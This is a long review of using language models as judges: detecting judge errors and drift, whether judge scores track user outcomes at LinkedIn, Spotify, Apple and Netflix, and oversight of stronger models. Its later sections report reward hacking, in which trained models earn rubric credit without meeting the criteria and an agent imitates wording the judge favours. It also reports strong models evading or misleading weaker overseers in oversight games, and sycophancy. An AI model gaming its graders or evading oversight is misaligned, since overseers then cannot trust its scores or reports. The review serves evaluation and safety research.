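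A cheaper way to detect problems is to compare several judges and have people review the cases where the judges disagree. Dussert proposes a system like this for monitoring legal compliance. It treats widely spread scores as a sign that a rule may be unclear, and sends the case to a person instead of averaging the scores. Dussert leaves testing this idea to future work.

Two judges that give different verdicts on the same output can't both be perfect, so disagreement can prove that a judge is making errors even when nobody knows the right answers. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this logic to standards below perfection. Its method considers every possible tally of how many correct answers are of each kind, and checks whether all the judges could meet a chosen standard under any of them. In an example with 25 comparisons of chatbot answers,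 no tally allowed both GPT-4 and a group of human graders to be right more than half the time on every kind of answer. The method can't identify which grader is failing, and agreement between graders doesn't prove that they are accurate.

An alarm that relies on disagreement between judges can miss many errors in practice, because judges often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. The nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. They gave different wrong answers on 22 of those, which the alarm could detect, but the same wrong answer on the other 29.

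Other signals can help a company choose cases for review. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) combines the panel's uncertainty with measures of how poorly a judge's verdict fits the pattern the method expects and how easily small changes to the input alter the result. On five benchmarks, the combined score was better at identifying likely errors, including some on which the panel largely agreed. But a company can't rely on these signals to reveal new content that misleads all the judges in the same way.

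### Telling a failing judge from a failing product

When scores fall, a company can re-grade a frozen set of old outputs. If their average grade moves by more than normal variation, the judge has changed. This works only if the company also freezes everything else the judge reads, such as the user's question or the product data.

Li turned this idea into a continuous test. The current judge regularly re-grades outputs that people labeled before monitoring began, while a separate test tracks the scores of new outputs. With 200 of these labeled outputs and one re-graded for every five new ones, the method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 simulated runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. After the change to stricter instructions, it correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers.

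The method needs enough frozen outputs. When Li simulated a harsher judge with only 50 frozen outputs, re-grading one for every 20 new outputs, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 98 of 120 runs. Repeated testing also requires statistics designed for it. A standard test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time will eventually raise one if someone runs it after every new grade. In Li's simulations, this happened in 75 percent of the runs where nothing had changed.

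A simpler check can work for large shifts. Sunkavalli found that re-scoring 20 essays would usually detect four of the five version changes, while detecting the smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, took about 100 essays. Pass-or-fail verdicts generally need a larger set because they carry less information than scores out of 1,000. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends an alert when performance on fixed cases moves by more than 5 percent, but with 20 pass-or-fail cases, one changed verdict would move it by 5 percentage points.

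Some of a judge's verdicts change from one run to the next even when the judge stays the same. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, ran the same version of GPT-4.1 twice on 500 comparisons, with identical instructions and the randomness setting at zero. The overall score moved by about one point, but 21.2 percent of the individual outcomes changed. A company should therefore run its old judge twice before comparing it with a new one, to learn how much the verdicts normally vary.

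The company can also run the test before it switches judge models. Zhang and Yang suggest about 200 calls to the judges on outputs of known quality. If more than half the scores have the same value, or the judge barely separates good outputs from bad, the company shouldn't use the new model. If the ranking of the outputs differs more than it does between two runs of the same version, the company should re-grade its older outputs or keep the old judge. If only the overall level of the scores has changed, it can adjust them. The test can underestimate the effect of a switch. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the verdict at the threshold changed for 12.5 percent of the test proposals but for 33 percent of a larger set.

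The judge and the product can also change at the same time. In half of Li's 120 runs with stricter instructions, the product had become worse too, but the method reports only the judge in such cases. Grading both months' outputs with both judges separates the two effects, as in this invented example:

| Pass rate | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Last month's outputs | 92% | 87% |
| This month's outputs | 89% | 84% |

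A dashboard would show a fall from 92 to 84 percent, with five points due to the new judge and three to this month's outputs. If the old judge is no longer available, its stored grades for last month still give the 92 percent, and the new judge can supply the other two figures by grading both months' outputs.

The remaining three points don't prove that the product is worse, because this month's outputs may include content that both judges misread. Kong and colleagues treat a lasting fall in the share of first drafts that pass as a sign that the writing model has got worse, but unfamiliar titles could also lower that share. A frozen set can't distinguish between these causes because it contains nothing new, so people have to check a fresh sample of the rejections.

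## Do better judge scores mean better outcomes for users?

An accurate judge can show that a product meets its policy, but users benefit only if the policy requires things that help them. LinkedIn and Spotify differ on how far a company can assume its policy does this. Le and colleagues argue that scores based on LinkedIn's policy are a more stable and diagnostic guide to the service's long-term health than raw interaction data alone. Their main evidence is that daily use rose in experiments that also improved the scores.

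Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*, a May 2026 post, gives judges a smaller role. Judges verify that a change meets a standard, and experiments validate it by showing whether real users respond as the company predicted. In the post's example, a team's judge flags recommendations that don't fit the people who receive them. After the team ships a fix, the judge can confirm that such recommendations have become rarer, but only an experiment can show whether the fix prevents the loss of trust that eventually makes people leave.

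LinkedIn and Spotify both use judges and A/B tests. They differ mainly on what to conclude when judge scores and user data conflict. When LinkedIn's poor-match rate jumped while its dismissal ratio stayed flat, Le and colleagues concluded that the ratio had failed to reflect a real fault. By Spotify's reasoning, when a judge's score changes but user outcomes don't, the judge may be measuring something that matters little to users.

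### Spotify's rollbacks

Only about 12 percent of Spotify's A/B tests end with the company shipping a positive result. Teams roll back about 42 percent of launched experiments to prevent harm to secondary metrics such as session length, crash rates and retention. Spotify's engineers write that "no evals or offline evaluation flagged those".

These figures don't measure how often judges are wrong. The 12 percent figure, from Spotify's *Beyond Winning* (2025), counts each restart of an experiment separately and includes many infrastructure changes that nobody expected to improve the user's experience. The 42 percent figure covers changes that failed to improve their target metric as well as those that harmed another one, according to Rydberg's *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point* (2026). Spotify doesn't report how many of these changes a judge had graded beforehand.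 A judge that reads recommendations also can't detect that the app crashes more often.

The rollbacks are better evidence that changes have effects nobody set out to measure. Spotify looks for these effects with guardrail metrics, which must not get worse, whatever the change was meant to improve. Rydberg describes features that draw people away from another part of the app, and gains that fade within weeks as the novelty wears off. Other changes help the average user but harm a particular group. Judge scores might reveal the harm to a group if the company graded that group's results separately. They would not show the lost visits to other parts of the app or the fading gains, which appear only in people's behavior over time.

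Spotify sells its experimentation platform to other companies, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. It also has a practical reason to use judges first, because its experiments draw on a limited pool of users. In one year, more than 58 teams ran 520 experiments on its mobile app's home screen. Teams can use a judge to discard weak candidates before testing the rest on users.

The judge may discard a change users would have liked, and nobody finds out because the change never reaches an A/B test. Spotify mentions that the software company Qodo's coding tests showed no improvement from Claude Opus 4.5, although the model had become much better at longer tasks. A company could estimate how often its judge makes this kind of mistake by A/B testing a small random share of the rejected changes.

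### LinkedIn's job alerts

LinkedIn's evidence comes from two successive A/B tests on its job alerts. In both, the company used the small ranking model distilled from its judge to help choose which jobs to send.

| Change | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Poor match rate, top ten | −28.9% | −50.9% |
| Good recall, top ten | +10.1% | +16.5% |
| Daily users | +0.12% | +0.13% |

All of these changes are relative and statistically significant. Le and colleagues add the last two to get the 0.25 percent rise in daily users that they credit to SAGE. They call this rise the job search product's largest step in growth for years.

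The fall in poor matches is the less surprising result, since the ranking model had learned from the same judge that measured it. Daily use is independent of the judge's grades, but it is an engagement metric, which Le and colleagues consider an unreliable guide to relevance. A member who opens LinkedIn because of an alert counts as a daily user even if the job is unsuitable.

Better matching also found more good jobs, which let LinkedIn send more alerts without lowering their quality. Le and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the rise in daily use. The other is that members saw fewer poor matches and came to trust the alerts more. The published results don't separate the two effects, and more alerts would probably bring more visits even if each alert were no better than before. Netflix's test of recommendation explanations had a similar limitation, since Kong and colleagues compared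 the whole feature with no feature.

LinkedIn could separate the effect of better matching from the effect of changing the number of alerts by testing four groups of members, one for each combination of old or new matching and old or new number of alerts. A difference between groups that received the same number of alerts would show the effect of matching quality alone.

The sizes of the gains also don't show whether better relevance or a larger number of alerts raised daily use. If the second test started from the improved version, then of every 100 original poor matches, the first change removed about 29 and the second removed about 36 of the remaining 71. Daily use rose by almost the same amount each time. A steady link between relevance and use could explain this, but so could two similar increases in the number of alerts.

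The claim about long-term health has some independent support. In the search experiment by Song and colleagues, people who were given worse-ranked results searched more at first but later returned less often. For job search, stronger evidence would come from following members for months to see whether better-scoring alerts led to more interviews and jobs.

### App downloads and show synopses

Apple's App Store experiment isolates a judge's contribution more cleanly. In *Scaling Search Relevance*, Apple trained a model with 3 billion parameters on human relevance judgments, had it label millions of pairs of searches and apps, and added those labels to the ranker's training data. The old ranker learned from the same kinds of data without the model's labels. In a worldwide A/B test, the new ranker raised the share of search sessions with at least one download by 0.24 percent, with gains in 89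 percent of the store's regional versions.

This is good evidence that a judge's labels can improve a product, but weaker evidence that raising relevance scores increases downloads. Downloads increased even though the new ranker barely improved Apple's relevance score for the top result, an NDCG based on human grades, which rose from 0.867 to 0.868. A similar score based on clicks and downloads rose from 0.646 to 0.652. Relevance may have improved by more than the average on rare searches, where downloads increased most.

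Netflix has directly compared a judge's scores with viewing behavior. *Evaluating Netflix Show Synopses with LLM-as-a-Judge* (Netflix, 2026) describes a judge that grades the short descriptions members read when choosing what to watch. The judge checks qualities such as precision, clarity, tone and factual accuracy, and agrees with Netflix's creative writers at least 85 percent of the time.

Most shows on Netflix have several synopses, and different members see different ones. The company measures how often people start watching after seeing a synopsis, and how often they stop soon after starting. The second measure matters because a misleading synopsis can attract viewers who then abandon the show. Earlier A/B tests had shown that both measures are short-term proxies for whether members keep their subscriptions.

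Netflix compared synopses of the same show. Comparing each show's average score with its audience would be misleading, because a popular show may also have better writers. Synopses with higher scores tended to attract more viewers and lose fewer of them, and precision and clarity were especially good predictors. The company can use the scores to find problems weeks or months before a show's debut, when it has no viewing data.

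The comparison doesn't show that raising a synopsis's score would raise viewing. Netflix acknowledges that it had no clean experiment that varied the scores. A synopsis that explains an intriguing premise might score well for clarity but attract viewers because of the premise, in which case making another synopsis equally clear might not raise viewing. To test whether higher scores increase viewing, Netflix could ask writers to fix only the faults the judge found, then show members the old or new version at random.

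### Can a judge replace the experiment?

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), who works at Spotify, treats whether better judge scores mean better outcomes for users as something a company can measure. He argues that agreement with human graders isn't enough. If a new chatbot writes answers that the judge and the experts both prefer but takes three times as long to reply, users may be worse off even though the judge is right about the answers.

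The company needs a record of how each past change affected the judge's score and how it affected users in an A/B test. If the two effects rise and fall together, the score can stand in for an experiment on similar changes. Schultzberg calls this trial-level surrogacy.

A simplified calculation shows how strong the relationship has to be. Assume that both effects follow a normal distribution and have averaged zero in the past. Then

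probability that users don't benefit = Φ(−ρx / √(1 − ρ²))

Here x is the new change's effect on the judge's score, in standard deviations, ρ is the correlation across past changes between the effect on the score and the effect on user outcomes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a change raises the score by two standard deviations and the correlation is 0.8, the probability that it fails to help users is about 0.4 percent. With a correlation of 0.3, it is 26 percent. A company that accepts a risk of 5 percent could ship the change in the first case but would need an A/B test in the second.

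Schultzberg's rule corrects for noise in both measurements, then uses this kind of calculation to decide whether to ship, test or drop a change. Across 183 interventions from an archive of experiments at the website Upworthy, judge scores were only weakly related to user outcomes, even though both were measured precisely. The rule sent all 183 to an A/B test. A judge of job matches might predict outcomes better, but LinkedIn would need many more than two experiments to find out.

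Some companies want judges to predict the winner of an A/B test. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, tested this for Squoosh, a company that sells such predictions. The team fixed its hypotheses and pass marks in advance, then showed Gemini 3 Flash screenshots of the old and new versions of web pages from 330 real tests.

Raw accuracy is almost meaningless here because published collections of A/B tests mostly contain tests that the new version won. Always choosing the new version would be right 75 to 85 percent of the time. That strategy would score zero on Cohen's kappa, and the judge scored 0.14. On tests with a statistically significant winner, the judge scored 0.11, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better.

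The judge's confident predictions looked more promising at first, with a kappa of 0.31 on the significant tests. But when Dooskin's team tried a stricter version of this approach on 109 other tests, the judge made 33 confident predictions and got 25 right (76 percent). Always choosing the new version would have been right 94 percent of the time. The judge picked the old version six times and was wrong each time, and it missed both cases in which the old version won. Its kappa was −0.10, although 33 predictions are too few to be conclusive.

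Fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience of A/B testing did no better. They predicted the outcomes of 50 significant tests and were right 48.5 percent of the time, about the same as tossing a coin. Yet they agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.53. Experts can share a mistaken idea of what works, so it is risky for a company to validate a judge only against its own experts. Experts may be better at judging job matches, because a posting usually states where the job is and what it involves, while a page's appearance may reveal little about whether people will buy.

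Predicting individual taste is also difficult. Ziabari, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment*, gave a language model Netflix members' viewing histories and rows of recommended titles. They asked it to argue both that a member would play something from a row and that the member would skip it. In 77 percent of 1,246 cases, both arguments passed a check for invented facts. One member skipped a row of romances and comedies. Their recent light-hearted viewing had suggested an interest in the row, but their longer history of watching intense dramas had suggested the opposite.

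After the researchers trained the model on what members actually did, its F1 score rose by 32 percent and it matched Netflix's existing prediction system. But a judge trained this way predicts engagement, so it has the weaknesses of engagement data that companies hoped to avoid by using judges.

Judges may still be better than other offline tests. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (2026), a judge's ranking of recommenders was closer to the ranking from an unbiased test than the ranking from ordinary offline testing was. But the unbiased test was also offline, so this supports using a judge to choose candidates for a live experiment more than it supports replacing the experiment with a judge.

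### When the judge and users disagree

Suppose LinkedIn tests a new version of its job search. The judge finds fewer poor matches, but members apply to fewer jobs. The policy the judge applies may be wrong. Someone who searches for "accountant" might want to apply for a job as a financial analyst, even if that is a poor match under the policy. Members may also have applied to more jobs in the old version because some job titles made the work sound better than it was.

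LinkedIn could distinguish between these explanations by tracking what happened to applications for jobs that the judge graded 0 or 1. If these applications led to interviews about as often as others, the policy would be too strict. If they almost never did, the old version was wasting members' time, and the fall in applications would be an improvement.

A judge may also have different information from users. A search engineer's post, *llm judges arent the shortcut you think* (2025), distinguishes how relevant a product is from how relevant its page makes it look. A judge that reads the full description might rate a job as suitable when members pass over it because its title is vague. In that case, the company should improve how it presents the job rather than change the policy.

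Judge scores and user behavior sometimes disagree because they measure different things, and both can be right. A job seeker may want results that match the query and also enjoy finding an unexpected opening. Netflix treats a synopsis's creative quality and its usefulness to members as distinct. Apple trains its ranker on both relevance and downloads, and chooses how much of each kind of data to include. An experiment can show how much a company loses on one goal by gaining on the other, but the company still has to decide how much each goal matters.

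This also limits Spotify's argument, because an experiment validates only the outcome it measures. Users liked OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update in its A/B test. Longer tests with more metrics might have revealed the harm, but only if someone had thought to measure it. Rydberg accepts that a guardrail metric may itself be "a proxy that might not matter".

### Whose judgment the policy expresses

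Product owners supply the human judgment in LinkedIn's system by deciding how strict the policy should be. Le and colleagues call the judge a "neutral auditor" because it grades only how well a result matches the query. The judge can apply the policy neutrally, but the policy still favors some interests over others. Under a stricter standard, job seekers see fewer irrelevant postings, but some employers get fewer applicants. Neither job seekers nor employers take part in the policy meetings that Le and colleagues describe.

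A company has good reasons to serve its users, who may leave if the search doesn't help them. Its interests can still differ from theirs, because it may gain from a visit that does nothing for the user. Experiments don't remove this problem, because the company chooses the outcomes they test, just as it chooses a policy. Spotify's engineers, for example, write that they test whether a change "drives the business outcome it was meant to" and limit the risk of harm to the business.

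A critic could also call policy-based judging paternalistic, because it lets a company overrule people's choices. LinkedIn automatically suppresses jobs with the lowest grades, including some a member might have wanted. The objection is stronger for chatbots, where a policy may cover how to respond to someone's beliefs or relationships. A person who asks for encouragement may not want a company to decide that criticism would be better for them.

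One reply is that a ranking based on clicks also reflects the company's choices, because people can click only on what it shows them. A policy can also hold a product to the user's own request, as when LinkedIn's judge rejects a job in Florida for someone who asked for New York. And people can prefer a standard they don't always enjoy. For example, someone may want honest medical advice but rate reassurance higher.

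This reply is most convincing when the request is clear and the policy follows it closely. It is less convincing when the company has to decide what a vague query means, or when it hides a result instead of ranking it lower. Ranking doubtful results lower would leave the final choice with the user, but it would make the list more cluttered. LinkedIn has published only extracts of its policy. Publishing all of it would also help, because users and employers could then object to particular rules.

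LinkedIn could also check whether its policy reflects what its members want by asking a sample of job seekers to grade the results of their own searches. If members consistently disagreed with LinkedIn's experts about a type of query, a judge that matched the experts perfectly would apply the wrong standard to those searches.

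## Does a judge still work when systems are trained on its scores or outgrow it?

A company normally tests its judge on outputs from a system that has never learned from the judge's scores. Once the company trains the system on those scores, the outputs change toward whatever the judge rewards, including things it rewards by mistake. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum:

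score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise in a judge's scores averages out over many outputs, but bias does not. Suppose a judge gives slightly higher grades to chatbot replies that end with a disclaimer. If two versions of the chatbot add disclaimers equally often, the bias cancels when the company compares them. Training on the judge's scores removes that protection, because a model can learn to add a disclaimer to every reply far more easily than it can learn to be right more often. The trained version then gets extra points for its disclaimers, which look like an improvement over the old version.

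### A ranker graded by its own teacher

LinkedIn used the same small judge to train its live ranking model and to measure that model's effect on job alerts. The judge's ratings showed 29 and 51 percent fewer poor matches in two successive tests. Le and colleagues report a kappa of 0.767 between the live model and the small judge, higher than the judge's agreement with LinkedIn's experts on job search (0.72). Part of the fall in poor matches therefore reflects the live model's agreement with the judge.

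In an invented example, 20 of every 100 results are poor. The judge flags 16 of the poor results and 4 of the 80 acceptable ones. It passes the other 80, of which 4, or 5 percent, are poor. A ranker that has learned the judge's verdicts replaces the flagged results with others that the judge would pass, and 5 percent of those are poor too.

| Per 100 results | Before | Half the flags replaced | All the flags replaced |
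|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Actually poor | 20 | 12.5 | 5 |

When the ranker replaces half the flagged results, the judge's count of poor matches falls by 50 percent, but the true count falls by 37.5 percent. When the ranker replaces all of them, the judge flags no poor matches, but five remain, all of a kind that this judge misses.

The judge's grades agree fairly well with the experts', so LinkedIn's members probably saw fewer poor matches. The experts could confirm this by grading random results from the old and new versions without knowing which was which. If the true rate of poor matches fell from 10 to 5 percent, about 430 results from each version would usually be enough to detect the fall. One person grading a result a minute would finish in two working days. It would take roughly 7,000 results from each version to find out whether the judge's grades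 exaggerated the fall by as much as in the example.

A ranker can benefit from resembling the judge even if it never learned from it. Balog and colleagues built a "perfect" ranking by sorting search results according to human assessors' labels, then compared it with rankings by language models. By the human labels, the perfect ranking scored 0.892 on NDCG and a ranker built on Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.747. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the perfect ranking scored 0.864 and the Gemini ranker 0.947. Rankers built on Google's older T5 models also beat the perfect ranking under this judge. The judge's scores hardly changed when a model rewrote the documents, so a bias toward machine-written text does not explain the result.

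The perfect ranking also had an unfair advantage, because Balog and colleagues built it from the same labels that the human score relied on. The experiment shows that these rankers and judges agree with each other much more than with the assessors, but finding out how often the assessors were right would require new human labels.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) deliberately made an evaluation circular by using UMBRELA, an open-source version of Bing's judge, to re-rank the results of competing search systems and then to grade them. Systems that received high scores from UMBRELA scored only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels. Among the top 20 systems, agreement between the judge's ranking and the human one fell to 0.44, where 1 is perfect. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) points out that a team can also create this problem by accident if its system and its judge share an underlying model or a similar prompt.

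### Training on rubric scores

LinkedIn's ranker learned by copying the judge's grades. Developers of chatbots more often use reinforcement learning, with a judge that checks each answer against a list of criteria. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

The model writes several answers to each prompt, so it has many chances to discover what the judge will accept.

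Training a system on a judge's scores can work well. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* to fix a fault caused by a simpler reward. Models rewarded for every correct final answer often reach it by unsound reasoning. For example, a model might cancel the 6s in 16/64 and get 1/4, which happens to be right. The researchers use the term "miracle step" for when a model gets stuck and then suddenly writes the correct answer. The model had probably memorized many of these answers. When the researchers asked it for an answer without any reasoning, the correct one was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83 percent of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63 percent for other kinds of unsound solution.

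Mang and colleagues wrote a rubric for each problem and trained a judge to grade the whole solution. They counted a competition problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts reached the right answer by sound reasoning. A model trained on final answers alone solved 26.7 percent of the problems, and one trained on the rubric scores solved 62.6 percent. Miracle steps became 71 percent less common. Some unsound reasoning remained, since counting only final answers would have raised the solved share by 21 points.

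Medical and scientific questions have produced worse results. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a much stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, three leading models from different companies checked the same answers against the same rubrics. The researchers counted how many of the criteria newly credited by the training judge all three models rejected.

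During training with the weak judge, the share of new credits that the panel rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on scientific ones. The model was increasingly learning to earn credit from the judge without satisfying the rubric. In a third of the rejected credits, the answer met only one of the criterion's two requirements. In another fifth, the answer was on the right topic but did not meet the criterion. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions, but about one-seventh as often, and its share of rejected credits did not rise.

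A more accurate judge did not solve the whole problem, because the rubrics were also flawed. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three-model panel compare a model's medical answers from before and after it was trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when it did not. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

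About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9 percent went to avoiding errors and other faults. A model can satisfy most of such a rubric by writing more, and the trained model's answers became longer and included more false claims. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by changing the weights. They also trained only once with each combination of judge and question set, and the panel may miss some of the same problems that the training judges miss.

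Differences in the rubrics may also explain why Mang and colleagues had better results. Their rubrics explicitly penalized logical flaws, and their problems had known answers. An expert can list the facts a good medical answer should mention, but not every way an answer might mislead.

A system can also exploit a judge without any change to the system's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that raised its score from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by repeatedly revising itself. Most of the gain came from imitating wording the judge favored. The agent found this weakness without any hint in its history, because changing its wording was easier than becoming more precise. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), models trained on judges' preferences won more comparisons scored by those judges, but the models' general abilities declined.

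### Separate judges, hidden criteria and fresh labels

The simplest safeguard is to evaluate the system with a judge that played no part in its training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, used GPT-4o-mini's scores to train a model on medical questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model every 20 steps. Both judges' scores rose at first, but the score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept climbing to 72 percent. On scientific questions, the score from Sonnet dropped from 67.5 percent near step 200 to about 46 percent at step 600.

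The size of the gap between two judges' scores proves little, because one judge may be stricter. But a constant difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. A company that watched only GPT-4o-mini's score would have kept training and ended up with a much worse model. Sonnet costs about 20 times as much per token, so it is expensive for grading every answer during training but affordable for occasional checks.

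Another remedy is to hide some of the criteria. At each step, Yang, Guo and colleagues left a random 30 to 50 percent of the rubric out of the reward, so no single criterion was sure to count toward it. A company has to hide near-duplicates together. If three criteria all reward clear organization and each is independently left out half the time, all three are left out at once only one time in eight. Hiding them as a group leaves all three out half the time.

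Late in training, hiding half the criteria raised the average score Sonnet gave the largest model tested by 2 points on medical questions and 7 on scientific ones. The scientific score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when no criteria were hidden. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have produced a better model than running the modified one to the end. Hiding criteria therefore reduces the decline, but the company still needs a separate judge to determine when to stop training.

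Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to choose a stopping point without a second judge. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how probable the same model would find those answers without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally negative, and it moves toward zero as the model learns to write as if it had been given the rubric. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak judge's own score kept rising almost to the end of training. However, the gap measures only how well the model has absorbed the rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept moving toward zero until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the original model when grading without the rubric.

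Only people can check whether the judge and the rubric still reflect what they want. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026), if people only correct an AI's proposals, those proposals bias their labels, and the errors compound when a company calibrates a judge on those labels. People could instead grade examples without seeing the AI's scores, but even trained experts get tired and miss details. In the paper's method, experts decide what information matters, and the AI only checks whether an output contains it.

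The labels also need to come from the system's current outputs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports recalibrating a code-quality judge six times against the same 54 expert-labeled repositories without fixing the problem. In the same paper, a judge tuned on ten cases came to fit those cases rather than human judgment in general. A company that repeatedly tunes its judge on one precedent set runs a similar risk, though a smaller one if the set has hundreds of cases. Netflix's weekly check is better protected because its raters see new explanations every time.

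### Work that people can't easily check

All these remedies require someone who can recognize a good output. A person who has the query and the job posting can settle most disputes about relevance in a minute or two. If an agent works on a company's software for a week, an expert may need days to check whether it did what it reported. A mathematician may need months to check a long proof, unless the proof is in a formal language that a program can verify. Without reliable labels, a company can't measure the judge's sensitivity or false-alarm rate, so it can't correct for them.

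Researchers study whether a judge can supervise a system that has outgrown it by having weak models judge stronger ones on questions with known answers. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this on nine tasks. In consultancy, one strong model argued for an answer and the judge questioned it. In debate, two strong models argued for opposite answers. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was little or no better than having the judge answer alone.

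When the consultant could choose which answer to defend, the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong. If a strong model is right 80 percent of the time and the judge accepts 90 percent of both its right and wrong answers, then 80 percent of the accepted answers are right, the same share as without the judge. Training on the judge's verdicts would also be as likely to reward a wrong answer as a right one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people using AI are often in the judge's position, because they have to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

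Engels estimated how often oversight succeeds as the gap in ability grows. In four games, a strong model tried to evade or mislead a weaker one that was supposed to stop it. Engels measured ability with Elo ratings, as in chess. A player rated 400 points below its opponent would win about one ordinary match in 11. At that gap, oversight succeeded an estimated 52 percent of the time in debate and 9 to 14 percent in the other three games. These figures assume the best possible chain of overseers, each supervising a slightly stronger model, and the success rates fall further for more capable systems.

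These games are harsher than ordinary grading, because most products have no incentive to fool their judges. But the research reviewed in *Insider Knowledge* (2026) shows that judges are vulnerable to deliberate evasion by systems and their developers.

Newer experiments have found conditions in which a weak judge can get useful help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested weaker models as judges of whether a stronger model's answers to programming problems and logic puzzles were correct. The stronger model also served as a critic that could agree or disagree with the answer. In three of five pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. In one of those three pairings, the answering model could solve 62.5 percent of the puzzles and the judge only 12.5 percent.

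The judge improved mostly by rejecting more wrong answers. A critic could point to an input that would make a program fail, and the judge could check that input. The critic made no difference in two pairings, and in both it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked less of the work itself once a critic was present, and treated the critic's opinion as evidence. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a company could test for both conditions on tasks with known answers before relying on a critic. It would not need a long debate, since a single critique provided nearly all the benefit.

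A weak model can also serve as the critic. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model commented on an 8-billion-parameter model's answers, and the larger model then revised them. Its accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 71.67 to 75 percent, a difference of two problems out of 60, which could easily be chance.

Jin and colleagues found larger gains with another pair of models, but the critic may not account for all of them. On a test of following instructions, the strong model produced at least one correct answer in 16 attempts for 78 percent of prompts on its own and 91 percent with the critic. When the researchers deliberately chose misleading critiques where they could find them, the figure was still 88 percent, so most of the improvement may have come from the chance to revise. On difficult science questions, misleading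 critiques eliminated the gain. The researchers also trained the strong model on useful critiques, but they selected these partly by checking whether the revised answer was correct, which a company can't do when nobody knows the correct answer.

### Stronger models make more similar mistakes

If the best available judge makes the same mistakes as the system it grades, it will approve them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures this similarity by adapting Cohen's kappa so that the agreement expected by chance depends on the models' accuracy. Suppose two models each get 80 percent of four-option questions right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right 64 percent of the time and they would choose the same wrong option about 1.3 percent of the time, so they would agree on 65.3 percent of questions. If they agree on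 75 percent instead, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.28.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Garg found the same pattern. More recently, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper kind of judge, and found that the two kinds tended to make the same errors, including with each vendor's more advanced models.

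All nine judges that Goel and colleagues tested also gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Without an answer key, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate. A judge from another company therefore reduces this bias only if it makes different mistakes from the model it grades.

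A judge without an answer key is also unreliable when it grades systems that have become more accurate than it is. Garg found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted errors they would also have made. They underrated more accurate models, a milder version of the reversal that Dorner and colleagues described. A company that kept an old judge while its product improved could mistake a real improvement for a regression.

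Encouragingly, Goel and colleagues trained strong models on the labels of weaker ones that had already learned the task, and the strong models overtook their supervisors. On average, their accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 percent, compared with 79.2 percent for the supervisors. They gained most where a strong model and its supervisor had made different mistakes. However, the study measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and did not prove that similarity caused the differences in grades or training.

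### When checking is easier than producing

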